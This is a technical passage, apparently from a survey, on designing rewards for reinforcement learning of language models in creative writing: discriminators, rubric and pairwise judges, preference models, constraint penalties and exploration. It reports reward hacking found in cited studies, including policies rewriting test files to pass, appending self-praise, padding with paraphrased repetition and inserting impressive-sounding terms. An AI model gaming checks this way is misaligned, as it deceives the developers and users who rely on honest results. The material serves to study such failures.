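Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone, but 50% of the policy's stories do. An ominous story then gets a reward of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17, while any other story gets 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50), or about 0.64, so training makes ominous stories rarer. If their share fell below 10%, they would get a higher reward than the others. The two rewards are equal, at 0.5, only when the policy matches the human share. A fixed score for single stories can't make the policy match that share, because the share is a property of many responses together.

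The feature map φ determines what the discriminator can learn. For bug fixing, φ removes the model's reasoning and keeps the corrected program. For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator receives only that description.

When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung up and down, and the policy won less often. The descriptions prevented this, but they leave out a lot. If Gemini's description omits the fact that every character sighs, for example, the discriminator can't penalise the sighing.

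### Why VARL multiplies the two rewards

VARL's reward is a product:

reward = pass × D(φ(y), x)

Here pass is 1 or 0, x is the prompt and y is the response. The table compares this with adding the two terms, for four invented responses.

| Response | Pass | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks human but fails | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Passes and looks human | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
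| Passes but looks unlike human work | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Passes by cheating, and the discriminator detects it | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the correctness and resemblance scores rewards a response for resembling human work only if it passes. Adding them would still reward the most human-looking failure when every rollout in a group fails. Multiplying therefore puts correctness first without a weight that the developer has to tune.

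The product also lowers the reward for cheating. The sum gives a detected cheat at least 1 point, more than any honest failure can earn. The product gives it almost nothing, so training does little to favor cheating over an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns its solution together with the file that tests it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. A policy trained only to pass the test soon learned to rewrite it. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of responses. Without the discriminator, more than 96% of responses involved cheating at every KL penalty strength tested. The sum performed much worse than the product on this task.

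On a bug-fixing task, the sum and the product performed about equally. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those of human programmers. A policy rewarded only for passing the tests reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program.

Using D directly as the reward for passing responses keeps them all above every failing one and limits the reward to the range from 0 to 1. A common alternative in adversarial training, the log-odds log(D / (1 − D)), would give the ominous story, with D at 0.17, about −1.6 for passing, less than the 0 for a story that failed.

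### Stories that win and still resemble human ones

For the story experiment, Damani and colleagues used 25,000 highly rated stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these stories, then trained it with reinforcement learning. A rollout passed the check if the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, preferred it to the human story for the same prompt. For the final test, GPT-5.5 made the comparison with different instructions, so the gains are less likely to come from quirks of the training judge.

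VARL raised the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.5 chose the policy's story over a human one from 2% to 22%. The policy's stories were still clearly worse by this measure, since an even match would be 50%. Training without the discriminator produced a slightly higher win rate but less varied stories.

To measure variety, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. They then calculated how evenly each model's stories were spread over the possible labels, and how far the share of stories with each label was from the share among human stories. The model trained on the judge alone wrote the least varied stories, and their labels differed most from those of the human stories. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and GPT-5.5 labelled 30% as overwritten, compared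 with almost none from any other model. VARL's stories were more varied than the judge-only model's and closer to the human shares.

The examples in the paper show how the alternatives fail. Asked for a story about humans who build their own portal to a realm of elves and dwarves, the fine-tuned model wrote about a man called Eric who takes a deep breath five times. The model trained on the judge alone wrote about "a pale and bloodless husk" and a doomed world, and began sentence after sentence with "It was the language of".

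A KL penalty could not replace the discriminator. Damani and colleagues tried three strengths, and even the strongest left the stories further from human writing than VARL did, while also limiting the gain in win rate. They argue that the penalty works token by token, whereas style is a property of the whole text. The reference model is probably also part of the problem, because fine-tuning had moved its stories further from the human shares, so keeping a policy close to it does not keep the policy close to human writing.

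The discriminator was not enough either. Without the judge, the policy stayed close to the human shares but its win rate barely improved.

The distance from human stories partly measures what the discriminator had learned to match, so it is not a fully independent test. Tone, originality and coherence are among the 15 features, and Gemini's descriptions also covered them. No human readers compared the stories.

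### Keeping the discriminator useful

Because the discriminator and the policy change together, the same story can earn different rewards at different times. This makes training unstable. If the discriminator becomes too good, it gives every rollout a probability near zero, and the differences that GRPO depends on almost disappear. If it forgets a habit that the policy has dropped, the policy can return to it. Damani and colleagues used several measures against these problems:

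- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, so that the policy never learns from an untrained one.
- It trains only on rollouts that passed, and so can't rely on obvious failures to recognise the policy's work.
- Half of the policy's responses in its training data are recent, and the other half come from the whole run so far, which helps it remember old habits.
- It stops training while it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly.

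In the story experiment, Damani and colleagues also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) because the Llama models did not train stably without one. They say these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. The method also requires thousands of human examples, which may be hard to find for a single author.

### Checks written from a reference answer

A simpler approach is to have a language model write checks as code, based on an example, instead of training a measure. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called RLVRR. GPT-4o-mini reads a reference answer and writes three to six short Python functions, each testing one feature of the answer's style. It also gives the functions weights that add up to 1.

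Suppose the reference is a letter of 180 words in three paragraphs. The checks might be:

| Check | Weight | Bulleted reply of 170 words in three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 210 words | 0.4 | Pass |
| Two to four paragraphs | 0.3 | Pass |
| No bullet points | 0.3 | Fail |

The reply's style reward is 0.7. GPT-4o-mini writes all the checks before training begins, so each training step took only 0.71% longer than with random rewards.

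The full reward is the average of this style reward and a content reward, which is based on keywords that appear in the same order as in the reference. Repeating a keyword lowers the content score. If the reference contains "Meta" and then "2021", a reply that uses "Meta" five times before "2021" scores 0.33, because only two of its six keywords match.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that rewarded the share of keywords present. The policy learned to write very long answers containing as many keywords as possible, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Leaving out the style reward lowered the average only to 28.3.

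The style reward stopped rising after about 60 steps, which suggests that the policy learned the layout quickly. The style checks mostly cover layout, such as length, paragraphs, headings, lists and bold text. Jiang and colleagues leave tone to the content reward, so a sarcastic letter and a kind one could earn the same style reward. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers, so RLVRR taught the policy to resemble another model rather than a human writer.

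### Restoring human sentence length and punctuation

Code can also compare a response with human writing directly. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October paper mainly about AI agents that do research. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue novels from Project Gutenberg, giving it about 2,500 words of a book and having it write the next 300 or so. At first, the reward came only from a judge with a rubric learned from expert writing. The rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human text gets 10, but the average sentence doubled in length.

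Li and colleagues then multiplied the rubric reward by a surface factor, the average of 12 scores that a program computes. Each score compares one feature of the continuation, such as semicolons per 100 words, with the author's real next passage:

z = |value in the continuation − value in the human passage| / standard deviation among human texts

The score is 1 when z is at most 1, falls linearly until z reaches 4, and stays at a fixed minimum beyond that. As with Singh and colleagues' word shares, too much or too little lowers the reward. The table shows some of the results.

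| | Human | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
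| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the code reward, sentence length and paragraphing moved most of the way back to the human values, and semicolon use almost matched them. The rubric score did not change, so the long sentences had not been necessary for a high score. But the use of dashes, question marks and exclamation marks barely recovered, and the share of distinct words fell from 0.55 to 0.54, further from the 0.58 in the human passages.

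The formula may explain the weak effect on dashes. Each feature counts for a twelfth of the surface factor, so getting one completely wrong lowers the reward by at most about 8%. Authors also vary in how often they use dashes, so a short passage with none may fall within one standard deviation of the human value and receive the full score.

Li and colleagues do not report whether readers could tell the two trained versions apart. The code can't correct anything outside its 12 features. One complaint about the original model was its poor similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". A human author could write a sentence with the same length and punctuation, so only a measure that considers meaning could penalise the simile.

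## Rewarding good writing with preference models and AI judges

Most measures that respond to meaning use language models, either as preference models trained on people's choices or as judges that apply a rubric. Both distinguish good writing from bad better than chance, but they also give higher scores to some features that have little to do with quality, and training amplifies those features too.

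### Fitting a preference model to people's choices

To collect the data, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The preference model is a language model adapted to output a number, r, instead of text. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

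If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the recorded choices:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the preference model scores the response that people chose 1 point higher than the one they rejected, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point lower. The pairs that the model gets most wrong therefore change it the most.

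The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it matters when a developer compares the score with a fixed threshold or multiplies it by another reward.

A recorded choice also doesn't include the reasons for it. If people prefer a story for its ending, the formula credits the story's other features too, including clumsy dialogue. Over many pairs, the effects of unrelated features tend to cancel out, but features that often accompany quality still get some credit. For example, if longer stories are better developed on average, the model learns to reward length.

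The formula combines different readers' preferences, as well as their reasons, into a single score. If half the readers prefer a plain story and half prefer an ornate one, the two stories get equal scores, just as they would if every reader thought them equally good. Training on such scores does not reward a policy for writing well for either group.

### How a rubric judge differs

A rubric judge needs no recorded choices, because the developer writes down what counts. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B to write short stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Their rubric has 16 main criteria. Six strengths, such as character depth and narrative arc, are worth up to 100 points together. Ten faults, such as over-explanation and predictable plots, can cost up to 151. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points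 for anything the rubric doesn't list:

story score = strengths − faults + unlisted strengths − unlisted faults

The separate scores show which qualities changed during training, and a developer can correct the rubric by editing it. Rajendhran and colleagues added "overwrought language" to the rubric's faults after finding that models trained towards its strengths wrote purple prose.

However, the developer has to guess how much each quality matters, and the judge has to interpret words like "voice". A rubric that subtracts points for faults also favours short stories, which have fewer sentences that could contain faults. To counter this, the *POLARIS* reward includes a factor that grows with the square root of the story's length relative to the target. A story a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward, before a separate penalty for missing the target length.

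A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as training goes on. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that a model's reward from a fixed rubric kept rising almost to its maximum, while the share of its stories that an outside judge preferred to the starting model's stopped improving. They then trained several models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Each model's score on its criterion improved throughout the 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

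### Padding, self-praise and impressive words

The best-documented bias of preference models is towards length. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a preference model's scores alone, and its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. The trained model earned higher writing scores than any other run in the comparison, but its IFEval score fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. Long responses break word limits, which the preference model did not penalise.

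Models also learn to praise their own work. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes responses that end with a long explanation of how well they meet the user's request, even when they don't. The researchers, at Alibaba, trained Qwen3-32B-Base in two separate runs, one with an ordinary preference model and the other with a judge that compared two responses at a time.

| | Mean response length | Mean length of self-explanation |
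|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 |
| Supervised training, no reinforcement learning | 1,251 | 125 |

The table in *Writing-Zero* gives lengths without a unit, but the proportions are still clear. If the total response length includes self-explanation, then self-explanation made up 22% of a response after training on the preference model and 4% after training on the pairwise judge. It also accounted for more than half of the difference in response length between the two training methods.

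The run with the preference model eventually produced largely unreadable text. This text still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a test in which a language model grades responses to about 1,200 writing requests. The readable responses from the other run scored lower, at 8.29.

Other shortcuts are harder to count. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words, using a preference model together with rewards for length and format. They list three habits that the model picked up:

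- It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", which reliably earned good scores.
- It repeated passages with small changes, which reached the required length without triggering the penalty for repetition.
- It inserted sophisticated-sounding terms that the text did not need, because the preference model slightly favoured them.

The second habit follows from the length reward. When the target is 3,000 words, an essay of 2,700 to 3,300 words gets the full reward of 1, and a shorter essay gets its length divided by 2,700. An essay of 1,350 words gets 0.5, and adding a paraphrase of the whole essay raises the reward to 1. Wu and colleagues added a check for repeated patterns, which made the most common shortcuts much rarer but did not eliminate them.

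The finished model had the highest WritingBench score in their comparison, at 8.69. But when Rajendhran and colleagues tested it on 180 short-story prompts, with their own rubric and GPT-5.4 as the judge, it averaged −27.1, compared with 18.5 for Qwen3.5-9B before any story training and 68.7 for stories by human authors. It repeated itself heavily and often wrote far more than the prompt asked for. WritingBench consists mostly of formal and professional tasks, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model writes good stories.

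### Comparing responses in pairs

The pairwise judge in *Writing-Zero* first writes criteria suited to the two responses, then writes a critique, and finally scores each response from 0 to 10. During training, one randomly chosen rollout in each group serves as the reference. Rollouts that outscore the reference get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1.

The main benefit of having a judge compare responses is that it has to pick the better ones. If it scores eight good stories separately and gives each 9 out of 10, the group gives GRPO no training signal. Comparison doesn't remove a bias by itself, because a judge biased toward self-praise can favor the response with more of it whether it compares responses or scores them separately.

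Motwani and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, and each rollout's reward was the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beat. They also varied the rubric. Some runs used all the criteria from the start, while others added a new criterion every 100 steps, giving it half the total weight and splitting the rest among the older ones. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's.

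| | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparison | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from pairwise comparison, and adding the criteria gradually helped only in combination with it. Three other orders of the criteria gave between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the result does not depend on one particular order. Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories in 70.5% of comparisons.

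On health questions, separate scores worked almost as well as comparisons when the criteria were added gradually, with gains over the starting model of 13.4% for separate scores and 14.6% for comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all of a treatment's side effects, are easier to score consistently than criteria for a good plot. Comparisons require more judgments, since a group of 8 rollouts contains 28 pairs for every criterion and a group of 16 contains 120.

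Judges can also favour a response because of its position. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. Their own judge initially preferred the second response, which they corrected by training it on every pair in both orders.

The evidence for pairwise judging in *Writing-Zero* is weaker than it looks from the table of lengths. The two runs differed not only in whether the judge compared responses, but also in the judge's training data and the reinforcement learning algorithm. The advantage was also small when both runs started from a model that could already write well. On 166 prompts, human raters preferred the pairwise run's response 28 times and the other run's 18 times, and called the remaining 120 a tie.

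*Writing-Zero* shows that a judge's accuracy on recorded human choices does not reliably predict how well it works as a reward. On one set of creative-writing pairs, the preference model matched human choices 64.7% of the time and the pairwise judge only 57.5%, but training with the pairwise judge produced the better writing model. The recorded pairs contain ordinary responses, so they do not test how a judge scores the self-praise and gibberish that appear only after a policy has trained against that judge.

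### A judge that gives its reasons

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a storytelling judge to explain each preference before stating it. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories but had not recorded their reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair. They kept about 1,400 analyses that led to the screenwriters' choice regardless of which story was presented first, and trained the judge on those. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge to predict the correct choice, using the remaining pairs and other pairs where several leading models agreed.

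On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry preference model of the same size, barely better than guessing.

Training with the more accurate judge, the one that gives explanations, also produced a better writer. Li and colleagues ran the same training with each of the two judges, and people preferred the stories from the explaining judge's run in 62.7% of comparisons. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, these stories won 59.1% of comparisons, lost 25.4% and tied the rest.

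But the policy never receives the explanations. As in *Writing-Zero*, each rollout gets +1 if it beats a reference and −1 if it doesn't, so a story that wins for its dialogue gets the same reward as one that wins for its plot. The explanations can therefore help only by improving the judge's verdicts. Those verdicts also reflect the screenwriters' taste, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not match that of other readers or cultures.

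### Adding a human story to the group

All these rewards compare the policy's stories with one another, so they can't reinforce a quality that none of the rollouts has. *POLARIS* adds a story by a human author to each group. The policy writes five rollouts for a prompt, and the sixth member is the published story from which Gemini had derived the prompt. The same judge scores all six. The human story's advantage is

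advantage = α × (its reward − mean reward of the rollouts) / standard deviation of the rollouts

The factor α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the rollouts average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the human story earns 0.60, which is 4 standard deviations above the mean. Once α reaches 0.4, the story's advantage is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so training makes the author's wording considerably more likely. The mean and standard deviation are calculated without the human story. Otherwise, its high reward would raise the mean, and training could make even the best of the policy's own stories less likely.

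Rajendhran and colleagues used 1,388 stories of at most 4,000 words each, from 100 anthologies. The table gives average scores on their rubric, with GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of the one used in training.

| | All lengths | 8,000 to 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Supervised training on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the rubric judge | 49.7 | 37.7 |
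| The same, with human stories in the groups | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 |

The rubric judge accounts for most of the improvement. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest stories, which were much longer than any in the training data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. Training the model to copy the same human stories, without a judge, made it far worse.

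In a blind test with two annotators, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the starting model, counting ties as half, and matched a model three times its size. The annotators liked the voice and atmosphere of the trained model's writing but found the language heavy, full of jargon and sometimes "try hard". The rubric had penalised overwrought language throughout training, so the penalty either missed much of it or was smaller than the reward for the strengths that came with it.

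The method also depends on the judge ranking human stories above the policy's. GPT-5.4's own stories averaged 72.4 on this rubric, higher than the human ones. If its judge scored a policy's stories that high, the human story's advantage would be negative on average, and training would make the author's wording less likely.

### When the best story breaks the word limit

A preference model can rate a piece of writing highly even though it breaks a firm requirement. Liao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, give the example of a request for a slogan of at most 15 words. A 16-word slogan gets a writing score of 9.0 and a 13-word one gets 8.9, so ranking by writing score alone would put the slogan the user can't use first. Subtracting a penalty for breaking the limit may not fix this, because a penalty that seems reasonable may be too small.

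Suppose the policy writes four stories with writing scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the best one is over the limit. A penalty of 0.1 lowers that story's reward to 0.8 and the group's mean from 0.6 to 0.575. The story's advantage is still +0.225, the highest in the group, so training reinforces it even though it is over the limit.

A penalty of 0.3, equal to the story's original lead over the mean, isn't enough either, because the penalty lowers the mean as well. If δ is the penalty, the story's advantage is

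(0.9 − δ) − (0.6 − δ/4) = 0.3 − 0.75δ

This is zero when δ is 0.4 and negative only when δ is larger.

The necessary penalty depends on the group. If the three best stories were over the limit and only the weakest kept to it, the penalty would have to exceed 1.2 before the best story's advantage became negative. RLMR, which stands for reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, therefore calculates a new penalty for every group:

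δ ≥ (n × r_max + n × γ − sum of all writing scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of stories, k is how many of them break a constraint, and r_max is the highest writing score among those k. The margin γ sets how far below the group's mean each of those k stories must end up. Liao and colleagues usually set γ to 0.5, but their writing scores cover a wider range than 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.05, the first group in the example needs a penalty of (3.6 + 0.2 − 2.4) / 3, or about 0.47.

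The four advantages are then −0.05, +0.12, +0.02 and −0.08. Training no longer reinforces the best story, but it pushes that story down less than the weakest one, which kept to the limit. RLMR guarantees a negative advantage for any story that breaks a rule, but that story can still rank above one that follows the rules. This preserves some of the information in the writing scores.

If every story in a group breaks a constraint, n − k is zero and the formula has no solution. RLMR discards such groups, along with those whose rewards are all very high or very low, and draws new prompts to replace them.

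### Why a partial success counts as a failure

RLMR uses a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to turn the request into a checklist and test the response against it. A response passes only if it meets every item. Liao and colleagues argue that in creative writing, a response that meets only some of the constraints is as unusable as one that meets none. An advertisement that starts with the right letter but doesn't fit the available space still has to be rewritten. Partial credit would also let the policy make up for missing a hard constraint by meeting several easy ones.

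The all-or-nothing rule makes RLMR discard many groups of responses when the policy often misses constraints. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each one half the time, independently of the others. Only about 3% of its responses pass, and RLMR discards the 78% of groups of eight that contain no passing response. If the reward instead counted the constraints met, the policy could learn from almost all of those groups. The all-or-nothing rule therefore suits a policy that already meets most constraints, as the 32-billion-parameter model did, scoring 83.4% on IFEval before training.

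The checker, being a language model, can also miscount words, and under this rule a single miscount turns a correct response into a failure.

### What RLMR achieved

Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with three simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. One used only the writing score, and another used only the constraint check. The third scaled both to between 0 and 1 and averaged them with fixed weights. In the table, WriteEval is the share of responses that a judge preferred to reference answers chosen by human experts, and ComplexBench tests combinations of constraints.

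| | WritingBench (1–10) | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training with either reward alone improved the quality it measured but worsened the other. RLMR improved both, and it also beat fixed weights on all four tests for two other models. For a fourth model, RLMR produced better writing than fixed weights but a slightly lower score on ComplexBench.

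The penalty formula accounts for only part of RLMR's improvement on WritingBench. Without the step that discards uninformative groups, RLMR scored 7.34, only 0.21 above fixed weights. Discarding those groups added another 0.59. On IFEval, RLMR did slightly better without that step, at 87.1%, so the improvement in following constraints seems to come from the penalty.

Human raters judged responses to 200 WriteEval prompts. RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against the model trained on the writing score alone and 33.5% against the fixed-weight model. Raters could also declare a tie, so RLMR did not necessarily lose the rest.

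In one example from an earlier version of Liao and colleagues' paper, a doctor wants to answer a patient's letter of thanks, using specified opening and closing sentences. The model trained on the writing score wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The fixed-weight model included both sentences, but the text between them was formulaic. The model trained with RLMR began with the required sentence and then praised the patient's courage and persistence during the treatment.

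### Adding, gating or multiplying

Developers can combine rewards in three basic ways: adding them, using one as a gate that decides whether another counts, or multiplying them. If one reward is a pass-or-fail check scored 1 or 0, multiplying by it is the same as gating. The table uses the earlier writing scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and shows the advantage of the best story, which breaks the limit in every case.

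| Rule | Only the best story breaks the limit | Only the weakest story keeps to it | All four break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 for a pass | +0.23 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| Add 1 for a pass | −0.45 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Multiply by 1 or 0 | −0.38 | −0.10 | 0 |
| RLMR, margin of 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Group discarded |

Adding the scores lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. The second row matches the fixed-weight rule in the RLMR experiments except for a factor of two, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. This rule works when most stories in a group keep to the limit and fails when most break it, which is common for hard constraints. But the policy can still learn about writing from a group in which every story breaks the limit.

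Adding rewards also requires a common scale, because otherwise the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence. Wu and colleagues therefore put the length, writing and format rewards on the same scale within each group before averaging their advantages. But the right length can still make up for poor writing, which is how disguised repetition can be rewarded.

A gate suits a requirement that nothing else can make up for. It can also limit reward hacking, like the preference-model threshold in the combined reward for verifiable constraints. The disadvantage is that the reward changes abruptly at the threshold, so under a 1,000-word limit, a story of 1,001 words can lose its whole reward, just as a story of 3,000 words would.

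When both measures are graded, multiplying them becomes a separate choice. Suppose a story scores 0.9 for writing and 0.5 for keeping to its outline, giving a product of 0.45. Raising the outline score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, but raising the writing score by 0.1 adds only 0.05, so the policy gains more from improving its weaker side. If the scores were added instead, both improvements would raise the reward equally. VARL's product reward follows the same principle.

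But a product works only if the scores can't be negative. Otherwise, a story that passes can earn less than one that fails, which earns 0, as can happen with log-odds in VARL. A preference model's scores can be negative because the zero point of its scale is arbitrary, so a developer has to convert them to a positive range first, for example with the function σ.

The *POLARIS* reward combines all three methods. A gate removes the story score if the output is nearly blank, highly repetitive or far from the requested length. The program then subtracts separate penalties for the same faults, so a failed story can score below zero, and multiplies the result by the length factor. That factor also shrinks negative totals, so without the separate length penalty, a bad story could get a less negative score by being short.

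## Checking whether the model can reach the behaviour at all

Training can reinforce a behaviour only if it sometimes appears in the policy's own rollouts, however well the developer combines rewards. Any KL penalty must be weak enough to let the behaviour become common. The reward must also be able to capture the goal, which is sometimes impossible when it scores each response separately.

### How often a group contains a success

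Take acrostics, poems whose lines begin with the letters of a given word. Suppose a program gives a complete acrostic 1 and any other response 0. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
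| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

If one rollout in a thousand contains an acrostic, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain none. The model learns nothing from those groups, because every rollout gets 0. It also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds, so the probability of a wasted group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports that, before training, Qwen3-1.7B either succeeded in all eight tries or failed in all eight on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems.

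A rare success still has a large effect on the update. If one rollout in 16 succeeds and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that rollout gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. Koyluoglu proves that the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The sum is therefore largest when half the rollouts succeed, but a single success in 16 still gives 48% of that maximum.

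Rare behaviours are difficult mainly because they take so long to appear. With 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand rollouts appears about once per step. One that occurs once in a million rollouts appears about once in a thousand steps, which is longer than many training runs.

A developer can estimate the starting rate by sampling from the model before training, but finding no successes proves less than it seems to. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give the upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence, after n failures in a row:

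1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If none of a thousand samples shows the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, but it could also be one in a million, and the test can't distinguish between them.

### Getting the first successes

One remedy is partial credit, which can give different scores to rollouts that all fall short. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures how useful a reward is by the share of prompts for which the rollouts' scores differ. Suppose an acrostic needs six letters and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Only 0.07% of its poems are complete, so an all-or-nothing reward gives a learning signal in 1.2% of groups of 16 rollouts. With one point per correct letter, scores vary in almost every group. Once training has raised the rate for each letter to 60%, 4.7% of poems are complete and 53% of groups contain at least one. The developer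 can then switch to the all-or-nothing reward.

Partial credit can be simple. For example, the averaged reward in Peng and colleagues' *VERIF* gives 0.5 to a response that passes one of two checks. But partial credit is also a new proxy, and it helps only if the intermediate steps lead to the goal. Each correct letter brings an acrostic closer to completion, but rewarding a model for using a word with two meanings may never lead to a good pun, as Pun-GAN's generic sentences show.

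Easier tasks can also supply early successes. At the same 30% success rate per letter, the policy completes a two-letter acrostic 9% of the time, and 78% of groups contain one. The Codenames training likewise moved from common words to rare ones. Koyluoglu automated the choice of difficulty for mathematics. The program sorted problems into nine bins by how many of eight tries the untrained model got right, and kept estimating how much the rewards in each bin currently varied. It drew most problems from the bins with the most variation, but occasionally tried the others in case they had become useful.

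The untrained model scored 37.5% on held-out problems. Ordinary training with randomly chosen problems raised this to at most 41.6%, and the adaptive selection raised it to 42.9% with no extra rollouts. This modest gain depends on having some problems that the model can already solve because, as Koyluoglu notes, no choice of prompts can produce a learning signal from a prompt whose success rate is zero.

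Hard prompts may become useful later, though, because what the model learns from one prompt can change its responses to others. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries gave equal rewards at first but different ones later in training. Permanently removing every prompt the model initially failed would have discarded those queries.

If the model can't succeed at any version of the task, the developer can first train it on examples, as Ogawa and Kawahara did with synthetic rhymes. This raises the probability of success before reinforcement learning starts, while hints raise it temporarily during training. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note that a response with probability p takes 1/p tries on average to find, and that a hint can raise p without giving away the answer. They added short hints such as "Pythagorean theorem"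 to about half the rollouts for each mathematics problem. A second term in the training loss then raised the probability of the successful responses given the original prompt, without the hint.

| | Rollouts per problem | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40.2% |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% |
| GRPO with hints | 8 | 48.9% |

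Eight rollouts with hints did as well as 32 without them. Without hints, the score fell again at 64 rollouts, so sampling more was not a reliable substitute for hints.

For a style, the hint could be an instruction. A model that never writes acrostics unprompted may write them readily when told to, so a developer could collect responses written with the instruction and train the model to produce them without it. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but checking whether the instruction works takes only a few samples.

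### What the KL penalty allows

A KL penalty can keep a behaviour rare even if sampling finds it. When a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(1/β)

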